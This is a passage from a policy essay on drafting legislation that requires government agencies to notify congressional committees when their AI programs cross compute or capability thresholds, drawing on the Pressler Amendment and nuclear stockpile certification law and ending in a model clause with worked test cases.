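Still, the President was a poor certifier. If he had honestly found that Pakistan had a bomb, he would have lost an ally in a war, so he had a strong reason to resolve every doubt in Pakistan's favor. The pressure also reached people much further down. Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence* describes how Richard Barlow, an analyst who had concluded that Pakistan had built a bomb, protested when a Pentagon official played down Pakistan's abilities in testimony to Congress, after which his superiors fired him.

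The Solarz amendment, also passed in 1985, cut off aid to countries that illegally bought American goods for nuclear weapons, but it let the President waive the penalty. In January 1988 the Reagan White House applied the amendment to the Pervez case, which put the finding on record, and then waived the penalty, which kept the aid flowing. The Pressler Amendment offered no waiver, so the President could keep the aid only by certifying. A drafter who wants honest findings should therefore separate them from penalties. If a crossing automatically froze a program's money, the certifier would face the same choice Reagan faced under Pressler.

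The Pakistan case is only partly comparable to AI. American officials had to judge Pakistan's program from intelligence reports, while an agency has its own model and can test it again next week. A confidential notice to a committee is also a far less serious consequence than losing an ally. But those officials were judging another country's program, and an agency head certifying an AI program may be judging work that he approved and defended at budget hearings.

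### The laboratory directors' letters

The law on the condition of American nuclear weapons relies on technical officials who sign their own assessments. Congress moved it from section 2525 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of Title 10 in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The text of section 6117 appears in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Each year, the heads of the three national security laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command must assess every weapon type they are responsible for. They must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and identify tests that would be useful but not essential.

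Each laboratory head must set up a "red team", including experts from both other laboratories, to challenge the assessment, and must summarise and discuss the team's findings in the report. The energy secretary's nuclear weapons administrator may add "dual validation teams", drawn from a laboratory that did not design the warhead, with access to all the test data. Every report must also describe anything that made it harder for its author to judge accurately.

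The reports then follow a fixed timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December | Each official reports to the secretary of defense or energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| 1 February | The two secretaries pass every report to the President "without change", with any comments of their own |
| 15 March | The President forwards everything to Congress, with any comments |
| 30 March | If the President has not done so, the laboratory heads and the commander brief the defense committees themselves |

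Superiors can disagree with a report, but they cannot edit it. They also gain little by holding it back, because the authors must then brief the congressional committees directly, though a briefing may contain less than the written reports. CounselStack's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* includes an earlier version of a companion rule that barred the President's representatives from punishing or constraining a laboratory director for giving Congress his own views. A rule of that kind might have helped Barlow.

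The timetable for nuclear weapons is much too slow for AI. A finding signed on 1 December can take 104 days to reach Congress, or 119 if the President does nothing. That suits weapons whose designs rarely change, but an AI program could replace its model twice in that time. An agency may also have trouble finding a red team, because an AI program may have no peers with the same expertise outside the companies that supply it, whereas each nuclear laboratory has two.

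Program heads also have less incentive to report than laboratory directors do. A director who reports a fault may receive money to fix it, while a program head who reports a crossing mostly gets questions. Directors send a letter every year, whatever they find, so a letter alone does not signal trouble. An AI notice goes out only when something has happened, which makes it more tempting to avoid.

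### Triggers that need no finding

The simplest way to deal with a reluctant certifier is to remove the need for one by tying the duty to notify to a recorded event. That event could be an official's signature on a training plan, a job log passing 10²⁵ operations or a model's second success in ten test runs. If evaluators record that second success on 3 March and the clause allows seven days, the notice is due on 10 March, whether or not anyone has signed a finding. Under the invented clause at the start, the seven days ran from the Inspector General's finding, so without a finding, no notice would have been due.

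Someone still has to record the event that sets off an automatic trigger, and whoever controls the log can delay or alter the record. The drafter should require that copies of job logs and test results go to an auditor as the systems produce them, so that later changes can be detected. This design doesn't suit every trigger. A log can show that someone gave an AI system permission to start training runs, but it can't show that human approval of the system's work has become a formality. The statute has to say who judges questions like that.

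### Signed statements that nothing has happened

In a negative certification, an official regularly signs a statement that no crossing has occurred. The Pressler Amendment used this method, and in one respect it worked. The cutoff of aid to Pakistan took effect in 1990 because the President did not sign, and no one had to find that the country had a bomb. A committee knows when to expect the signature, so its absence attracts attention in a way that a missing notice cannot.

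The method's weakness is that signing can become a habit. A committee that compared the statements from 1987, 1988 and 1989 would have learned nothing about how Pakistan's program had changed. A useful statement has to contain facts that someone can check, and the people who sign should have direct knowledge of the program:

> On the last working day of each month, the program head and the head of evaluation shall each sign a statement that no model in the program has met a trigger in this Act since the last statement. The statement shall list every test begun in that period, with its result, and attach any staff member's written disagreement. If either does not sign, the agency head shall notify the committees within three days.

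The list of tests matters because a manager who only had to state that they knew of no crossing would have a reason not to look for one. The list would also have forced the director in the earlier example to disclose both of her March tests or sign a false document. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a document that the law requires someone to submit to Congress, so the statute should require the signed statements to go to Congress. To save the committees' time, the agency could send the statements in quarterly bundles and report only missing signatures immediately.

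### A second certifier

The drafter can also name someone who may act if the first certifier does nothing or finds no crossing. The nuclear law has a version of this in its 30 March briefing. For AI, the second certifier should be able to make the finding as well as deliver it:

> The evaluator shall send every result to the program, the Inspector General and the director of CAISI at the same time. If the Inspector General finds no crossing, or makes no finding within five days, the director of CAISI may make a finding within the next five days. If the agency head has not sent the notice within seven days after a finding, the person who made the finding shall send the notice on the eighth day. The agency may add comments to a notice but may not change it.

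Under this clause, the committees would hear within 18 days of the result as long as the director of CAISI acted, even if the Inspector General and the agency head both did nothing.

A second certifier's value depends on where it gets its information. In the earlier example, three offices each do their job properly in 80 percent of real crossings. The second certifier is equally reliable and can send the notice itself.

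| Arrangement | Real crossings that reach the committees |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, one certifier, one sender | 51% |
| A second certifier who sees the same measurement | 74% |
| A second certifier who can also order a new test when the first measurement fails | 87% |

In the second row, the evaluator must produce a proper result (0.8), and then either the first certifier and the sender must both act (0.64) or the second certifier must act (0.8). That gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.2) ≈ 74 percent. The power to order a test adds another 13 percentage points, because it is the only protection against a program that never produces a proper result. These figures assume that the offices fail independently. If the White House pressures all of them, the gain will be smaller. That is a reason to choose a second certifier who reports to a different boss than the first.

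Two certifiers also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly finds a crossing in 5 percent of the cases where there is none, about 10 percent of those cases will lead to a notice. That rate is acceptable when the notice is a confidential letter.

### What the executive would object to

Secrecy is the most obvious objection. Every additional person who knows what a model can do could leak it, and an adversary could learn from a description of its abilities which defences to repair. This is a good reason to keep the list of recipients short, but a weak one for not telling Congress at all. The nuclear reports go to Congress, in classified form only, even though they discuss faults in weapons that an enemy would want to know about.

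Foreign policy can give an administration another reason to avoid a finding. In 1987 the State Department worried that a quick reaction to the Pervez case would weaken the President in talks with the Soviet Union. Findings under the Pressler Amendment were public because each President directed the secretary of state to publish his certification in the Federal Register. A classified AI notice would avoid most of this diplomatic difficulty, but it would keep the public from judging whether the certifier was honest.

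A more serious objection is that certification could interfere with the chain of command. Agency officials work for the President, and presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make their subordinates report to Congress without White House review. An outside certifier might also second-guess a commander about a system he needs. Under the nuclear law, the President receives the reports six weeks before they are due in Congress and can attach his own view. This is a workable compromise, and an AI clause could adopt it with a two-day review. The certifier should determine only facts about the model and have no say in whether the agency uses it.

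An agency may also object that it doesn't have time for certification. It can usually keep working, since it has to give notice but doesn't need permission. However, the 14-day wait suggested earlier, before anyone connects a model to operational data or an outside network, could do real harm in an emergency. A clause can let an agency head waive the wait by signing a written reason and notifying the committees within 48 hours. If agencies used the waiver every month, the wait would have little effect, so the committees should also get a yearly count of waivers.

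### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations for private developers. In the U.S. House bill, an under secretary of commerce licenses these organisations after checking their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. A developer must hire one if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The organisation assesses how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally, and reports at least every six months.

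Several of the bill's rules would suit a state program:

- The developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the report must describe any important limit on that access.
- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer has no chance to soften it first.
- A named person certifies that the report is accurate, leaves out nothing material and comes from a qualified team without conflicts of interest.
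- The verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it.

The last rule gives the verifier a reason to report bad news. But the developer still chooses and pays the verifier, so a reputation for leniency helps a verifier get hired.

Inside a classified program, the verifier must be independent of the agency as well as the AI industry, because the agency controls the building, the contract and often the security clearances. An agency that dislikes a report could let the contract lapse or suspend the lead evaluator's clearance. To prevent this, Congress could pay verifiers from a separate budget line, have an inspector general assign them for fixed terms, and let only a different agency withdraw their clearances, with notice to the committees. Verifiers could work on site without taking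 notes away, as the bill allows for audits of private developers, provided the agency could not alter or delete the copy of their findings kept there.

Suitable verifiers may be scarce, because the firms with both cleared staff and the skill to test frontier models probably already sell to the agencies. Barring a verifier from any other work for the agency for two years before and after the verification would reduce this conflict of interest, but it could leave almost no candidates for a small program. In that case the better verifier may be another part of the government, such as an Energy Department laboratory testing a Pentagon model, with a licensed firm checking its methods twice a year.

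## Combining triggers into one clause and testing it

No single trigger does well on all three tests. The table compares the four, with the certifier who would usually suit each one.

| Trigger | Objective? | Hard to manipulate? | How soon? | Usual certifier | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the clause says what to count | Yes for a large new run, no for fine-tuning | Before training | Inspector general or auditor with the logs | Misses a skill that takes little compute to add |
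| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes, if the clause fixes the test conditions | No; a weak test gives a low score | During training or after it | Outside evaluator measures, inspector general certifies | Gives a capable model a low score |
| AI research automation | Permissions yes, speed-up no | Permissions fairly, the rest no | Permissions early, percentages late | Inspector general for permissions, specialists for speed-up | Relies on records the program itself creates |
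| Expert judgment | No, though an auditor can count the answers | No | Possibly before any test | Named experts, some from outside | Experts see a danger and keep quiet, or never see it |

The triggers fail in different ways, so one can make up for another. The drafter still has to decide how to combine them, and the choice between "or" and "and" can matter more than any of the numbers.

### Any, all or in sequence

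California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal to regulate private developers, joined its triggers with "or" in one draft and "and" in the final version. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two. The May draft covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

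Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Over time, its first version would have covered more models, because better methods produce the same performance with less compute. The second would have covered fewer. If a training run cost $120 million in 2024 and the price of computing halved in two years, the same run would cost $60 million in 2026 and fall outside the bill, although the model would be just as capable. A cost condition would work even worse for an agency that owns its chips, because no one charges it for using them.

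A third way is to put the triggers in sequence. Heim and Koessler recommend this for companies, with compute as the first filter and capability tests as the second. If the test results are reassuring, a company can drop precautions it took after the first stage. A notice clause can use the same order but doesn't need that release, because a low score is weak evidence and a notice is a small burden. Under such a clause, a program whose planned compute meets the trigger must send a short early notice and run evaluations. It must then send a full notice if a test result or an expert finding meets the capability trigger.

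Suppose the compute trigger fires for 80 percent of real crossings, the evaluation for 70 percent and the expert panel for 60 percent. When there is no crossing, they fire 30, 5 and 10 percent of the time. If they err independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for a full notice | Real crossings reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 98% | 40% |
| All three | 34% | 0.2% |
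| Sequence, with tests and a panel only for programs above the compute level | 70% | 4% |
| Sequence, with tests and a panel for every covered program | 88% | 15% |

Requiring all three triggers nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of real threshold crossings. That might suit a rule that shuts a program down, but not one that only notifies the legislature.

In a strict sequence, shown in the third row, a model that stays below the compute level never reaches the second stage, so the legislature learns of only 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 70 percent of crossings. Testing every covered program raises that to 88 percent. Most of the remaining 12 percent would still set off the compute trigger and produce the short notice, so the committees would get some kind of notice in 98 percent of cases. This version also spares the committees a full set of test results every time somebody plans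 a large training run.

These figures are invented, and the errors of real triggers would be correlated. For example, a program that hides its best checkpoint from the evaluators will probably hide it from the panel too.

### One program on the calendar

Suppose a program starts training on day 0 and performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Its total passes 10²⁶ operations on day 12 and reaches about 7.8 × 10²⁶ when training stops on day 90. Evaluators finish their tests on day 120 and find a dangerous capability. An expert panel reports the same capability on day 135, and the agency head signs a finding on day 165. The research-automation trigger never fires because people review every training run and do most of the research.

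The agency has seven days to send a notice after each event, except that a notice about planned compute is due 30 days before training.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Legislature learns by |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | None; the start date sets the deadline | Day −30 |
| Compute in the logs | Run passes 10²⁶, day 12 | Day 19 |
| Evaluation | Tests finish, day 120 | Day 127 |
| Expert judgment | Panel reports, day 135 | Day 142 |
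| Research automation | None | Never |
| Agency head's finding | Signature, day 165 | Day 172 |
| Any one suffices | First event, day 12 | Day 19, or day −30 if plans count |
| Compute, evaluation and panel all required | Last event, day 135 | Day 142 |
| Those three plus the agency head's finding | Signature, day 165 | Day 172 |
| All four triggers required | None | Never |
| Sequence | Plan, then test result | Short notice by day −30, full notice by day 127 |

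On day 19, the training run has 71 days left, so the committees can question officials while the model is about a fifth trained. By day 172, training has been over for 82 days, and the evaluators have known the result for 52 days.

The row for all four triggers is the most alarming. This program trained a very large model, failed a safety test and worried its own experts, but a clause joining the four triggers with "and" would never require a notice, because people were still doing the research.

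Under the sequence, the short notice also makes a later silence easier to spot if it gives the planned end of training and the test dates. A committee that has heard nothing more by day 127 would then know what to ask for. The full notice could come much sooner if evaluators tested checkpoints during training. If the day-60 checkpoint already had the capability and the test took five days, the full notice would be due 55 days earlier, by day 72.

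Seven days is a realistic allowance. A Senate bill on the security of Pentagon AI suppliers, S. 5601, uses the same period, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Large contractors would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about any incident or development that poses an acute national security risk, and the secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The bill concerns espionage, theft and sabotage and sets no capability level, but its two deadlines would work well in a capability clause when a contractor runs the program. If the contractor's logged total passed 10²⁶ on day 12, the agency would know by day 15 and the committees by day 22. Without the first deadline, the agency's seven days might not begin until the contractor chose to report the crossing.

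### Keeping the levels current

To keep thresholds for private developers from becoming outdated, section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security increase the compute threshold by regulation. The Under Secretary can also increase the revenue and spending figures that determine which companies have the heaviest duties. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. Changes take effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

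The Under Secretary cannot lower a threshold. This is odd because the section also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, also describes only a power to raise thresholds.

A power only to raise the threshold makes some sense for private firms. As computing gets cheaper, start-ups and universities can afford training runs that once only the largest companies could. Heim and Koessler point out that this increases the burden of a fixed threshold without making a model above it any more dangerous. Researchers may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless. Raising the threshold eases the burden in both cases, and a company below it knows that officials can't extend the law to cover it without a vote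 in Congress.

Hardly any of this applies to a notice duty on the government's own programs. There are no start-ups to protect, and agencies would only have to send a letter and give a briefing. Efficiency gains let agencies build more capable models below the threshold each year, and under the same review rules the official could only raise the threshold, which would exempt even more capable models. If the duty became law on 1 January 2027, the first review could be as late as 1 January 2029, and a change made that day would take effect at the end of June. If efficiency improved 2.5 times a year, a program could by then do with 10²⁵ operations what took 10²⁶ when the duty became law.

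Two years is also a long time between reviews. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing a compute threshold at least every couple of months. They also note that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms, and can lower it as well as raise it.

Even an agency that can both raise and lower the threshold may be slow to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them, a process that can last from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. American law exempts military functions and agencies' internal management from the comment procedure, so Congress could probably let thresholds for government programs change much faster.

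The official also needs an office. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, observes that the bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, with no Senate confirmation and no authorized budget. The post also notes broken cross-references. For example, section 3(f) refers to a compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions there are numbered, and the threshold is in paragraph (12). A court would probably read the reference as Congress meant it, but an agency's lawyers might choose not to read it that way.

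The bill may change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A notice clause can keep its levels current in ways that do not depend on an official choosing to act. One is to write a reduction into the statute. A level of 10²⁵ in 2027 that fell by 60 percent each January would match an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year:

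| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute level | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

If the true gain were six times a year, the 2029 level would be nearly six times too high. If progress stalled, the committees would receive more needless notices each year. By 2032 the level would reach 10²³, the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models, and lowering it further would achieve little.

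An expiry date forces the legislature to look at the law again. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would end its testing program for private models after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is risky for a notice duty, because an administration that dislikes the duty could let it lapse if Congress did nothing. It would be safer for the trigger levels to expire and the duty to continue. If Congress set no new levels by the end of 2031, every covered program would have to send a notice, which would give the agencies a reason to ask for better levels.

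Legislative consent is another safeguard. The same bill would let the energy secretary propose a replacement for its 10²⁶ definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by enacting a joint resolution. That stops an official from quietly raising the level, but it also makes lowering it just as difficult, which is a mistake when efficiency is improving. Letting a committee approve changes on its own would probably be invalid in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can alter legal duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A more practical rule would let an agency lower the level by notifying the committees and require a new statute to raise it.

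Test details belong in a classified annex because they change too often for any of these procedures and some are too sensitive to publish. Congress already does something similar for intelligence spending in its yearly intelligence acts, which refer to a classified schedule of amounts. The committees must hold their own copy, because an annex that only the agency can read would repeat the problem with Executive Order 14409. The compute level and the existence of the duty can stay in the public text.

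### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and would need work before anyone introduced it. It uses the definition of "covered program" suggested above, with the minimum size set at 10²³ operations.

> (a) At least 30 days before a covered program does either of the following, the agency head shall notify the committees of the plan and its test dates:
>
> (1) begins training that planners expect to take a model above 10²⁵ operations or to make it match the reference model in the Annex; or
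>
> (2) adopts a model already above either level.
>
> The operation count includes work by anyone on the model and on any model used to make it. An unknown figure counts as above the level. Agencies that share a model count as one program, and each shall give the notice.
>
> (b) An evaluator from outside the program shall complete the Annex tests on the program's models every 30 days during training, within 10 days after training ends, and before operational use.
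>
> (c) The agency head shall send the committees all results and expert answers within seven days after:
>
> (1) a model first meets a test level in the Annex;
>
> (2) two of the five Annex experts each estimate at least a 10 percent chance that a model has, or will have within six months, a listed or comparably dangerous capability;
>
> (3) anyone lets an AI system start a training run it designed, or change one, without prior review by a named person; or
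>
> (4) a required test is late or inconclusive.
>
> (d) After an event under (c)(3), tests are due every 10 days.
>
> (e) No official needs to make a finding for these duties to apply. If the agency head misses a deadline, the Inspector General shall send the notice the next day.
>
> (f) The compute level falls by 60 percent each 1 January. The agency may lower any level by notifying the committees. Only an Act of Congress may raise one.

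Paragraphs (a) to (c) form the more open kind of sequence. A program below 10²⁵ operations sends no early notice unless its model is expected to match the reference model. Evaluators still test the model, however, and any one of the four events in (c) triggers a full notice. The clause leaves out the monthly signed statements discussed above, which a drafter could add in another paragraph.

### Five test cases

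**A fine-tuned commercial model.** An agency adopts a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends five days fine-tuning it to break into networks. The committees receive the early notice 30 days before adoption. The evaluator must finish testing by day 15, counting from the start of fine-tuning. If the model meets the level, the full notice is due by day 22.

This works only if the annex has several levels, because the commercial model may already exceed the lowest one when the agency adopts it. The clause also omits the extra notices suggested earlier for each tenfold increase in an agency's own training. A skill the tests missed could therefore go unreported, even if the agency had put much work into it.

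Suppose two agencies split a training run. The first trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and hands it to the second, which plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ more. Neither agency passes the 10²⁵ level alone, but the clause counts operations by anyone, so the planned total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ and both agencies owe an early notice. If the first refuses to give its figure, the second must treat the model as above the level.

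Two agencies could also train separate copies and then average the parameters into one model. Averaging takes almost no computation and might not count as training, but the combined model would already be above the level when either agency adopted it. Secrecy is the harder problem. If the two projects are in separate compartments, the lawyers in one may not know that the other exists. An inspector general with access to only one agency can't add the figures together, so someone with access to both would have to do it.

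Suppose that in 2027 a researcher finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. A program uses it to train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations that performs as well as an older one trained with 6 × 10²⁵. The yearly reduction in the compute threshold comes too late to cover this model, because the threshold does not fall to 4 × 10²⁴ until January 2028.

The reference model in (a) covers this case if the planners know in advance how good the result will be. The idea comes from the May draft of SB 1047, which compared models using "benchmarks commonly used". People could argue about which benchmarks those were, so the clause names one model and one set of tests. If the planners don't foresee the improvement, the committees get no early notice, but evaluators still test the model within 30 days because the program is well above the 10²³ minimum.

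The program on the calendar above postponed all testing until training had finished. Under the clause, its first test would be due on day 30. Missing it would require a full notice by day 37, which is 90 days earlier than the notice that followed the actual test result. Each further missed test would require another notice, so the agency would gain nothing by waiting.

A recent House bill has the opposite default. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a private company's model, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government misses its deadline, the company may deploy the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is fair to a company, which shouldn't suffer for the government's delay. In a state program, the government owns the model and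 controls the schedule, so a missed deadline has to count against the government.

An agency could still meet the deadline by running a superficial test. To prevent this, the clause relies on the annex to specify the tools, running time and number of attempts, and on the evaluator to report a poorly set up test as inconclusive.

**Rapid research automation.** A program lets AI agents design and start their own training runs, and its research soon moves three times as fast. The program must notify the legislature within seven days of giving the agents that permission, before anyone has measured the speed-up.

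After that, testing has to keep pace. If tests start every 30 days and last five days each, a capability that appears just after evaluators pick a checkpoint could take 42 days to reach the committees. In that time, a program running at triple speed would make 126 days of ordinary progress. Paragraph (d), with tests every ten days, cuts the delay to 22 days, but that still allows 66 days of ordinary progress, and evaluators may not be able to finish serious tests that often for long.

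The clause would not detect acceleration at the company that supplies the model. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress passed it, an agency could attach its supplier's disclosures to its own notice.

### Where the clause still fails

The first problem may be too many notices. Most leading commercial models already exceed 10²⁵ training operations, so an office that uses one to summarise meetings would have to give the same early notice as a unit that uses one to attack foreign networks. The agency could list routine uses in a quarterly table instead of sending separate notices, but someone would have to decide which uses are routine. This exception should not cover any program that fine-tunes its model or connects it to weapons,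 raw surveillance data or foreign networks.

The clause also does little to cover increases in scale. If an agency adopts an unmodified model for a small trial and later runs 12,500 copies, the expansion may not trigger a new notice, because the early notice was given long before and the test scores may not change. Requiring a separate notice for each tenfold increase in the chips a program uses to run its model would fill this gap. The definition also excludes small specialist models, such as a chemistry tool below 10²³ operations. Lowering the minimum for every model would bring in a large amount of ordinary software, so it would be better to remove the minimum only for a short list of dangerous subjects.

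The committees cannot use this clause to discover a program that an agency never acknowledges. Every deadline starts with a plan, a log or a test, and the committees can use these only if someone has admitted that the program is covered. An auditor who can compare records across agencies might find an undeclared training run, but probably not a few weeks of fine-tuning.

An agency faces no penalty for failing to notify Congress, and the courts are unlikely to impose one. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court turned away six members of Congress who sued over a loss of legislative power, because they had suffered no personal injury. The committees would have to rely on hearings, subpoenas and control of the budget. A drafter could strengthen budget control by barring an agency from spending money on operational use of a model until the evaluator has finished the required tests. A program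 would then lose funds for refusing to test, but not for reporting that its model had crossed a threshold. This would avoid the fault in the Pressler Amendment, which gave the certifier a financial reason to find that nothing had happened.
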